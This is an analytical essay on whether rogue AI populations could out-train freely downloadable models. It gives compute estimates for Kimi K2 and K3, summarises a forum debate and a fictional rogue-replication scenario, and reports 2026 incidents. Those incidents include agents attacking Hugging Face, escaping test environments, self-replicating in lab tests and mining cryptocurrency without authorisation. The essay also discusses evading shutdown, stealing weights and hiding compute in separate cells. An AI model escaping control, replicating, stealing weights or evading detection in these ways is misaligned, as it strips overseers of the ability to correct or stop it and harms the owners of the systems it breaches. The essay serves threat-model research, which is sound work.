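# Could rogue AIs train a better model than the best one they can download?

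## Rogue AI populations, open-weight models and the break-even condition

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run and copy themselves without any person or organisation controlling them. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web, typing commands, and writing and running code. A rogue population would need computers, which it could rent with money it earned or take by hacking, and a model to run on them. Several companies publish capable models that anyone can download for free. A population with enough computers could also try to train a better one itself. Few people have directly asked how many computers that would take.

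The wider term for such a situation is loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), a framework for managing such incidents, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. The definition has borderline cases. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the forecast *AI 2027*, counts many agents as rogue even though they still pay their earnings to whoever launched them, because nobody controls them any more. A gang that runs agents on hacked computers and can switch them off is a different case, though the arithmetic of training a model would be much the same for the gang.

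*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists what autonomous replication requires: earning money, getting hold of new computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting when security measures get in the way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also lists extracting the model's own weights from the controlled environment that holds them. Agents that run on a freely downloadable model can skip that step, since the weights are already public.

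By December 2026, agents had hacked into outside systems and broken out of their test environments, and in a laboratory test they had copied themselves from one hacked machine to the next. A full escape, in which agents keep themselves running beyond anyone's control, was still hypothetical when *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) surveyed the incidents in October. No case has been confirmed since.

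### Has a rogue agent ever trained a model?

No public account describes a rogue AI training a better model than the best one it could download. In the biggest incident so far, in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, and about 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They were trying to get past a hacking evaluation rather than train a model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

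Palisade Research ran the laboratory test in May 2026. An agent broke into a machine, copied a weight file of about 119 gigabytes onto it and started a working replica that could attack the next machine. The end-to-end success rate for Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade had told the agents to replicate and had pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. The more important limit here is that a replica has the same weights as the original, so copying enlarges the population without making its members more capable. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, in a study with links to Alibaba, that got out of its test environment and used computers without authorisation to make money by mining cryptocurrency.

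Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that agents at the testing lab Irregular switched their underlying model without anyone telling them to. This is the nearest thing to an upgrade, but switching models is much closer to downloading one than to training one.

Rogue AIs would also have to keep control of their machines for the weeks or months that a large training run takes. The evaluation group METR catalogued 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It judged that some came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require, but that making one robust against a determined shutdown effort was well beyond agents' observed capabilities. That judgement predates the July attack, and the underlying skills have improved quickly. Success on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. There is also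 some doubt about which agents are already running on the open web. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers have found likely traces of agents on at least 14 websites and could not link most of the newly found sites to any company. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed.

### Weights, training and FLOP

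A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. If its makers publish that list, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The file in the Palisade test was about the size of a large video game and would download in under three hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which tracks open-weight models, estimated the gap at four months (*Open-weight models*).

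Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of making a model. The model receives a stretch of text such as "she put the kettle on the" and gives a probability to every possible next word. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, such as "stove". The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

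Further training is any training that starts from an existing model. A plumbing firm might download an open-weight model and train it on ten thousand old customer emails to draft replies in the firm's style. The firm does not have to teach the model English, because pretraining already did. Further training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

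Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A good gaming graphics card manages roughly 10^14 FLOP per second on the kind of arithmetic that language models use.

A simple rule gives the training compute of a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

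The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training needs per active parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP, because at every layer the program computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass to the previous layer.

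The word "active" matters because many large models use a design called mixture of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass, so they add nothing to the training compute for it. They still learn from the tokens they do receive, but each expert is trained on only part of the text.

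A hypothetical model of realistic proportions might have a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 suggested that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that makers of recent open-weight models use about 20 times that ratio. That comes to 400 tokens per active parameter, or 16 trillion tokens for this model. By the rule, training it would take 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A single gaming card at full speed would need about 1,200 years. Counting all trillion parameters instead of the active ones would overstate the compute by a factor of 25.

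The computer running the model must still keep all trillion parameters in memory that it can read quickly, because the router may select any expert at any moment. At one byte each, the parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes, and a gaming card typically has 32 or fewer. A population running on home computers might therefore be unable to run the best open-weight model, or might run it only very slowly by splitting it across many machines. The relevant comparison for such a population is the best usable download, meaning the most capable open-weight model that its own hardware can run.

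Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. A developer whose methods are twice as efficient can therefore train an equally capable model with half the FLOP.

### The break-even condition

Let C_r be the compute that a rogue population can usefully spend on training a model from scratch, after its losses to slow connections and machines that drop out. Let C_o be the compute that went into the best open-weight model. Let *a* be any algorithmic advantage the population has over that model's makers, so that one FLOP in its hands does the work of *a* FLOP in theirs. The self-trained model draws level when

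a × C_r ≥ C_o

The left side is the population's effective compute, with the makers' efficiency set to 1. The condition assumes that models trained with equal effective compute are about equally capable, which is only roughly true.

If the population knows exactly what the makers know, *a* is 1 and it must use as much compute as they did, which is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model. It would need just under 10^24 FLOP if its methods were four times as efficient as the makers', and 7.7 × 10^24 if they were half as efficient. Published improvements do not raise *a* for long, because the makers of the next open-weight model can read them too.

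C_o also changes over time. A population that starts a nine-month training run has to beat the best open-weight model available on the day the run ends. If the makers of open-weight models double their training compute in the meantime, the run needs twice the effective compute that seemed enough at the start. C_o is lower for a population on weak hardware, because it then refers to the best model the population can download and run, but the population's own model has to fit on the same hardware.

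Most of what the condition leaves out would make it harder for the population to break even. The population would need training data, which makers of open-weight models usually don't publish. Sixteen trillion tokens of decent quality are hard to collect and clean, though a downloaded model could write some of them. The population would also need to run experiments, because C_o covers only the training run that worked, which the makers reached after smaller trials and probably some failures. If the population spent half its compute on its own trials and failures, it would need twice as many machines.

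The break-even condition's most serious omission is further training. Makers train their models further before release, so a figure for C_o that covers only pretraining is too low. More importantly, the population can also train the download further, so a self-trained model should be compared with the download plus whatever the same computers could add to it. If effective compute simply added up, the further-trained download would always be better, because C_o + (a × C_r) is larger than a × C_r whatever the value of *a*. Training from scratch could produce a better model only if the downloaded model learned poorly from further training, or if its design wasted much of what better algorithms or the population's own hardware could offer.

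### Three uses for the same computers

Suppose a population can spend 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of what it took to train the invented model, and its machines have enough memory to run that model.

The agents could download the model and run it. Running a model needs only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the budget is enough for roughly 480 billion tokens. The agents could use those for earning money, breaking into more machines or whatever else they were trying to do.

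The population could download the model and train it further on about 160 billion tokens. That is 1% as much data as the model was originally trained on, but the population could choose all of it to suit its needs, for example to make the model better at hacking or to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

The population could instead train a model from scratch. With the same ratio of data to parameters, a hundredth of the compute is enough to train a model with a tenth of the active parameters on a tenth of the data, or 4 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens. Without an algorithmic advantage, the population would have used all its compute to train a much weaker model than the one it could have downloaded for free.

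So long as a population is in this position, stealing more computers gives it more copies. Further training may improve each copy somewhat, but its basic ability depends on what other people release or fail to protect. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, puts its rogue AIs in this position in late 2026. They can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. They become much more capable the next year, when the weights of a far stronger model leak and most of the population quickly switches to it. Nothing in the public record matches the scenario's count of 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, but switching models requires no unusual abilities, since agents have already done it without instruction.

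Many copies of a model can be dangerous even without a better model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But if a rogue population can only add copies, each copy can be no more capable than the best model the population can obtain, and developers can limit that by securing their weights and being careful about what they publish. Past break-even, the limit would depend on the population's own computers. A better model could help it seize more computers, which it could use to train an even better model, even if nobody released any more weights.

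## The positions and the people who hold them

The closest thing to a public debate about whether rogue AIs could improve themselves is a 2024 comment thread on the forum LessWrong. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, complained there that people paid too little attention to AIs that could copy themselves and survive without human help, an ability discussed there as autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI with this ability could start a rogue population.

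Segerie argued that an AI could multiply by earning more than its hardware costs to rent. If a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can save up, rent a second GPU and start a second copy. The number of copies then grows exponentially until something stops it. Copies that are better at surviving make more copies of themselves, so Segerie expected selection to make the population more capable over time. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once AIs could adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown.

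The replies were mostly about whether such a population could keep up with the leading AI labs. The commenters did not compare a self-trained model with a free download, so applying their views to that comparison takes some inference.

### Rogue AIs would fall behind

The main reply came from Richard Ngo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he did not find ARA a compelling threat. He argued that rogue AIs would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less compute. Once they were spending a lot of money, they would also have to fool the police.

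A population of rogue AIs small enough to hide would have little compute for training, and getting more would make it easier to find. Ngo thought that rogue AIs using millions of dollars' worth of compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which people have many ways of detecting. It might be hard to stop them from committing crimes, but it should be fairly easy to stop them from buying compute with the proceeds.

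Another commenter under the post made an economic argument for the same conclusion. Before AIs can run themselves, companies will run human-controlled fleets of agents that earn money and rent more computers. Competition among those fleets should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the compute. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent on it can earn only $1.05 an hour, a rogue copy can survive, but it has to work for 20 hours to pay for one GPU-hour of training. Low margins matter less to a rogue population that gets its money from extortion or takes computers without paying.

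Improving as fast as the labs would not even be enough for a population that starts behind. Suppose its effective compute is *G* times too small to match some target. Each year the population's effective compute grows by a factor of *r* and the target's by a factor of *s*. Then

years to catch up = log(G) / log(r / s)

A population of rogue AIs that starts with a hundredth of the effective compute it needs will catch up in about 6.6 years if its effective compute quadruples every year while the target doubles. If both double every year, it never catches up.

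Ngo made an exception for superintelligences, which could do all of this. The argument covers AIs from roughly human level to slightly above it. Ngo worried more about the millions of such AIs that people would deploy on purpose, some of them to do AI research. More skilful rogue AIs wouldn't obviously change the conclusion, because the labs would have AIs at least as skilful and far more chips to run them on.

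### Losing to the labs and losing to a free download

Ngo compared rogue AIs with the labs, but a freely downloadable model is easier to beat. Suppose a lab spends 100 units of compute on its best model and an open-weight developer spends 10. A population of rogue AIs with 20 units could beat the open-weight model without matching the lab's. So on Ngo's argument, training is pointless only if rogue AIs would fall further behind the labs than the open-weight developers do.

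Rogue AIs would probably be better off downloading a model than training one, because open-weight developers are so close to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimated the gap at four months. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, ran a set of benchmarks on models from several eras and found that the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved with each generation. Even if rogue AIs managed to train a model only six months behind the labs' best while being hunted, which would be astonishing, they would still have done better to download one. By this measure, beating the best downloadable model is nearly as hard as matching the labs. SemiAnalysis warns that benchmarks leave things out, however. If open models are worse at real work than at tests, they are easier to beat than a four-month gap suggests.

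The gap is small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation lets open-weight developers reach a given level with less compute of their own. A rogue population would have to distil too to get the same saving, but the strongest teacher it could use freely is the downloaded model it is trying to beat, and a student model rarely ends up much better than its teacher. The population would need accounts with the labs to use a stronger teacher, and the labs could close those accounts.

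The target looks much easier to reach when measured in compute, though. The invented model in the previous section took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. The run would therefore take about 300 GPU-years, or 1,200 H100s for three months. Nvidia has sold millions of H100s. A population of rogue AIs could have enough of them for this run and still have far less compute than any lab.

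At Segerie's price of a dollar an hour, those GPUs would cost about $2.6 million to rent. That covers a single run that works the first time, and the best real models may well need more. Even so, Ngo's point about compute doesn't settle whether rogue AIs could train a model of this size. The point about detection is stronger, since Ngo expected a rogue operation to become easy to notice at a few million dollars. The population would have to keep the machines working together for three months without being noticed.

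Free downloads also weaken Ngo's wider conclusion that rogue AIs would become irrelevant. Rogue AIs can stay close to the labs without improving themselves if other people keep publishing better models. Alvin Ånestrand, who wrote the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, expects them to stay a few months behind the best closed models for this reason. Some might do better by running on a closed model through a paid account, at least until the company noticed. Better downloads therefore give rogue AIs less reason to train their own model and also make them more dangerous.

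### Training the download further

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* limits its rogue AIs to fine-tuning and better scaffolding. In its narrative, the public briefly panics in mid-2026 over whether they might improve themselves. Experts reassure people that the rogue AIs don't have enough computing power for meaningful progress, and that even the labs' own models speed up research only slightly. Some rogue AIs nevertheless join people in online communities that work on improving AIs. The narrative doesn't specify how much compute the rogue AIs have or would need.

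It does describe what they spend their effort on. About 70% only earn money, another 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states, and the remaining 10% have various other aims, some destructive. A population like that can't decide, as a single organisation could, to put all its GPUs into one training run. Fine-tuning suits it much better, because a single agent or a small group can do it.

Segerie's idea about selection also fits further training better than training from scratch. Copies of the same download have identical weights, so selection can act on them only if they differ in their instructions, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Ngo objected that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed, and replied that most of the improvement would come from the open-source community, which keeps finding ways to shrink models and run them across many machines. Rogue AIs could get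 those methods for free, as they do the models.

In early 2025, a LessWrong commenter suggested that a model may have abilities at release that nobody yet knows how to bring out, which would mean further training might add a lot. The commenter was discussing a proposal to stop releasing open-weight models before they could do AI research on their own, with full ARA as the cutoff, and thought it wouldn't be enough for this reason.

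The example was Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. At the time, nobody could cheaply make it reason at length before answering. The commenter said that by February 2025, fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples was enough. If DeepSeek had not released its reasoning model R1 by then, the old Llama model would have become the best open-weight reasoning model without any new pretraining. The commenter expected that once the labs had models capable of ARA and AI research, people would similarly find ways to fine-tune older open-weight models to do both.

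The commenter wanted to judge open-weight models by their training compute and their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They argued that tests at release show only what people can get out of the model at the time, and nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Someone replied that policymakers would never accept perplexity as a measure, and that a limit on training compute would come too late for Llama 3, which was already out.

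If this is right, the downloadable model that a self-trained model has to beat may keep getting better long after its release. The methods that bring out the extra ability can also need very little compute, which suits a population that has little of it. But we can't tell from a model's training compute how much hidden ability it has. In the Llama example, one important skill was easy to add, but other skills might need much more training or a better base model.

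### The scenario's forecast and the events of 2026

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a developer in early 2026 builds the first AI capable of going rogue. The first wave of rogue AIs starts about six months later, when someone releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people then deploy it carelessly, and others launch rogue agents on purpose, often giving them some cryptocurrency to start with.

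The necessary abilities did arrive roughly on time. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests at Anthropic. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

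The scenario's rogue population hasn't appeared. In September, well after the scenario's date for the first wave, Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, still described an escape as something that could be on the horizon. A few copies could be running unnoticed, but the scenario's 100,000 would be hard to miss.

A simplified test leaves out the work of finding money and staying hidden for months, which may explain the gap between what agents can do in tests and what has happened. The scenario also relies on many people deliberately launching rogue agents and paying their first bills, and perhaps few people want to. Segerie wrote in 2024 that ARA might be six months or five years away, and the evidence from 2026 still fits most of that range.

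A real population might also start on much worse hardware than the scenario's rented data-centre machines. Zhou and Freeman had in mind devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They thought replicators on such devices might take days to double in number but would be hard to stop, because they would have no central machine to switch off.

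Rogue AIs on TV boxes could run only small models, so their target would be lower. At 400 training tokens per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of the compute for the larger hypothetical model. But TV boxes are poorly suited to training, and small models are often free to download too.

### Training their own model could pay

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the 2024 thread, agreed with Ngo that ARA was not very worrying on its own. But he thought the situation would look fairly scary if an AI capable of ARA also had even a "moderately potent" ability to improve itself, including by training successor models. He argued that an AI could improve itself in so many ways that developers would struggle to show in advance that a model couldn't manage any of them. His main concern was that rogue AIs might overtake labs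 that had chosen to slow down. Ngo replied that without a big slowdown, rogue AIs would have to be really good at either surviving or improving themselves to make up for their lack of compute.

Greenblatt thought rogue AIs might have an advantage in labour. Human AI projects never have enough skilled researchers, while a rogue population with decent research skills could put huge numbers of copies to work. Ngo answered that more workers would make the population easier to detect and shut down. Greenblatt also acknowledged that the labs would have vast numbers of AI workers of their own.

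AI labour also takes compute, because a chip that is running a copy as a researcher can't train a model at the same time. A population could take the compute needed to train the invented model and instead use it to have that model write about 48 trillion tokens. That would be a good use of the compute if some of those tokens led to a much more efficient way to train. This would matter most if progress depended more on techniques than on compute. Segerie feared that case most, because open-source developers were not far behind on techniques.

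Donald Hobson made the boldest claim in the thread, that rogue AIs might have more compute than the labs, especially if the labs obeyed the law and the rogue AIs didn't. He suggested that a population good at hacking might take over more than 90% of the internet. But most devices on the internet are things like phones, routers and televisions, so 90% of the internet would include a much smaller share of the compute useful for training. The labs' own data centres would also be among the hardest to break into.

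Others thought smaller amounts of compute would be easy to get. Greenblatt pointed out that to keep rogue AIs away from legitimate compute, governments would have to stop people from buying or renting ordinary server boxes with eight H100s. Another commenter had rented three of these a week earlier without any identity check. Hjalmar Wijk added that rogue AIs could pay people to buy GPUs in shops, or to set up fake AI start-ups that bought them. They could then put the GPUs in ordinary office buildings. The 1,200-GPU training run would need 150 boxes for three months, 50 times as many as the commenter rented.

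One commenter calculated that rented boxes could probably run a very large model over an ordinary data-centre internet connection of one gigabyte per second, though a slower connection or a model with fewer active parameters could make this impractical. The commenter assumed a model with about 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active, split across 20 boxes. For each token, a box does its share of the work and sends about 32 kilobytes to the next box, so the connection can carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, each box would do 3.75 × 10^15 operations per second, which the commenter put at 20–25% of its capacity.

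This makes training harder to justify. A population with 20 good machines could probably run almost any open-weight model, so it would have to train a model better than the best one it could download, not just the best one that fits on a gaming card.

Wijk mainly argued that rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate. They might split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that finding one cell wouldn't lead the police to the others. This would work well for running copies but badly for training one model, because the cells would have to keep exchanging data for weeks and investigators might be able to follow the connections.

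Wijk explicitly did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs or match a well-resourced company, and expected their access to GPUs to get worse as people took more care over who received new chips. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that rogue AIs might train a competitive open-weight model, because 5% of the world's GPUs is far more than the 1,200 in the example. The harder part would be getting enough GPUs into one place, or connecting them well enough, without being caught.

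### Why train a model if you can steal one?

Another commenter in the thread asked why rogue AIs with good hacking skills wouldn't steal the labs' progress instead of improving themselves. This is a serious problem for Hobson's argument, because the skills that get rogue AIs a lot of compute might also get them a better model than they could train.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* follows roughly this path, although people do most of the stealing. In early 2027 the US government uses a powerful closed model called Agent-2 for autonomous cyber operations, and some of its copies rent computers from cloud companies. One provider notices customers who pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads. Either the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them on the dark web. Other people trick copies of Agent-2 into handing over their weights. Within a month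 anyone with enough compute can get the model, and the rogue population grows to about a million by April.

Stealing a lab's model also makes it harder for rogue AIs to train a better model than the one they have. They would have to surpass the lab's model, when even matching an open-weight one would have been difficult.

Stealing a model isn't always the easier option, though. A population might break into thousands of badly protected university or company servers and still fail to get into a leading lab. It might also steal a lab's training methods but not the weights, and use those methods to train its own model more efficiently. A stolen model might also be too big for most of the population to use. Ånestrand thought Agent-2's size would keep the number of rogue copies below a few million.

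So training makes most sense for a population that is good enough at hacking or deception to keep many data-centre GPUs but can't get a lab's weights. Such a population could exist, but the case is fairly narrow. If its hacking improved much more, it would probably do better to steal a model.

### The main points of disagreement

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How much compute does it take to match the best open-weight model? If it's a few million dollars' worth, a secret training run is at least imaginable. If it's a hundred times that, Ngo is probably right even without the argument about detection.
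- How much compute could a rogue population use for a single training run? Hobson's 90% of the internet is the wrong thing to count. The machines need decent chips and connections, and the population has to keep them for long enough.
- Who would gain most from better algorithms, a small population or the companies whose models it is trying to beat?
- How much can further training add to a download, beyond cheap gains like the one in the Llama example?
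- Will companies keep releasing better open-weight models? In the earlier example, a population that started 100 times short needed 6.6 years to catch up with a target that doubled every year. If the target stopped moving, it would need 3.3.

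## How much compute the best open-weight models represent

Kimi K2 makes a good first target because its developers published both of the numbers that the training-compute rule requires. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the model in July 2025. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for any one token, and Moonshot's Kimi Team pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as they reported in *Kimi K2* (2025). The rule then gives

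6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which is about four-fifths of the compute for the hypothetical model in the earlier sections. At the same speed and price as before, the run would take about 240 GPU-years, or 950 H100s for three months, and the GPUs would cost $2.1 million to rent. Moonshot used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

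The figure excludes some of the work of preparing the training data. Good text is scarce, so the Kimi Team had a language model reword some of it. In a test on an early version of K2, a copy trained on ten passes over the same encyclopaedia text answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while a copy trained on a single pass over ten rewordings of that text answered 28.9%. A rogue population could reword text with a downloaded model as large as K2, using about a third as much compute per token as training takes.

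Real training runs can also use their chips less efficiently than the calculation assumes. The developers of A.X K2, a cheaper Korean model, planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the run used the whole 70 days, each B200 averaged about 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, only a third more than the 4 × 10^14 assumed here for an H100, although the B200 is more than twice as fast on paper.

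### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

By late 2026, K2 was no longer the best open-weight model. Moonshot had released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, in July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token, according to the abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, or how many GPUs it used and for how long, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Any figure for K3's training compute is therefore an estimate.

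Each trillion training tokens would have taken about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as for K2, training took just under 10^25 FLOP. If it kept K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, training took 50 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Data from two other models suggest a figure near the middle of that range. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot had already trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make Kimi K2.5, for a total of about 30 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rival from April 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI's compute estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 33 trillion tokens. Training K3 on 30 to 33 trillion tokens would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese explainer includes a guess that Moonshot had thousands of H100-generation GPUs, and running 5,000 of them for 100 days would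 supply 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. So 2 × 10^25 is a reasonable central guess, though the true figure could be as low as half that or as high as somewhat under double.

Renting that much compute at $1 per GPU-hour would cost about $14 million, and the run would occupy 6,300 H100s for three months. Ngo expected a rogue operation to become conspicuous well before that scale, but the cost is still far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that would settle the question on cost alone.

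Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training done after pretraining. Moonshot did not start a new pretraining run. The extra training raised the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks from 56% to 61%. The company put the model's weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

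The compute for this stage is also undisclosed, but it was clearly large. Even for the original K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers in which a model can attempt tasks) across training and evaluation. Both figures come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A population that matched K3's pretraining would have a model that predicts text as well as K3's base model. To match K3.1 Pro, it would also have to build millions of practice environments or find existing ones.

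### How fast the target moves

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists this score and the training compute for some of the leading open-weight models. The compute figures are from Epoch AI, except for K3's, which is the central guess above.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
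| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | no score |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 2 × 10^25 | no score |

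The compute used to train the best open-weight models hardly grew in 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 took only about a quarter more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but scored 13 points higher. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. Most of DeepSeek's gain must have come from further training and better methods. If a population of rogue AIs had set out in December 2024 to match DeepSeek-V3 and taken a year to do it, their model would have been far behind the best one they could download by then, even though the compute used to train the best downloadable model had barely grown.

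The compute needed to match the best open-weight model also rose in 2026. Moonshot complained in its K3 report that open developers had put their effort into reinforcement learning and left most of their models at around a trillion parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 was an attempt to catch up on pretraining. It took roughly seven times as much compute as K2, released a year earlier, with a range of three to ten times. Moonshot also puts K3's efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, so rogue AIs that knew only K2's methods would need even more compute to match K3.

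That growth is not a sound basis for a straight-line projection, because the compute used to train the best open-weight models had earlier fallen sharply. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from July 2024, uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost 13 times K2's compute and probably more than K3's, though Llama 3 405B is much weaker than either. The break-even condition accounts for this difference in efficiency through *a*, the population's algorithmic advantage. A population using 2025 methods could have matched Llama 3 405B with a small fraction of Meta's compute, but by then it could download K2.

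The best open-weight model also changes every few months. By Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of its reasoning model R1 led the open models for about two months, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for about four, DeepSeek-V3.2 for two, and K2.5 for two to three, until newer models passed it in April 2026. The error ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact changes of lead are uncertain. K2 never led this index, although in July 2025 it was the top open model on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. K3.1 Pro's weights came out a little over three months after K3's.

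Suppose a rogue population had begun a nine-month training run in early February 2026 with just enough compute to match K2.5. It would have finished in early November, the week K3.1 Pro became available. Matching even K3's pretraining would have taken more than three times as much compute as the run used. A shorter run leaves less time for better open-weight models to come out, but it needs more machines at once. Matching K3's compute in one month would take about 19,000 H100s.

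If the population did train a model better than the best download, its lead would last only until the next good release, probably two to four months later, unless it kept training. That is a small benefit for having to hide thousands of GPUs for three months.

### How far the best download trails the closed models

Epoch AI estimated the four-month gap between open and closed models by comparing them on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between those two dates.

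The measured lag depends a lot on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamplings, which is generous to the open model. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

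Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because open-model developers tune more heavily for public benchmarks. The leading labs also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and a model without enough public results gets no score.

The gap is wider on narrower skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put open models 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model on its cyber index. Open models also trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, based on 60 photos from three IKEA builds. These results are consistent with the four-month figure, because an average over many benchmarks includes plenty of coding and mathematics, where open developers have concentrated their effort, and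 progress there can hide weaknesses elsewhere.

K3's results are uneven. It scored 91.2% on a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%, according to a newsletter summary of *Kimi K3*. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that required it to take full control of an operating system.

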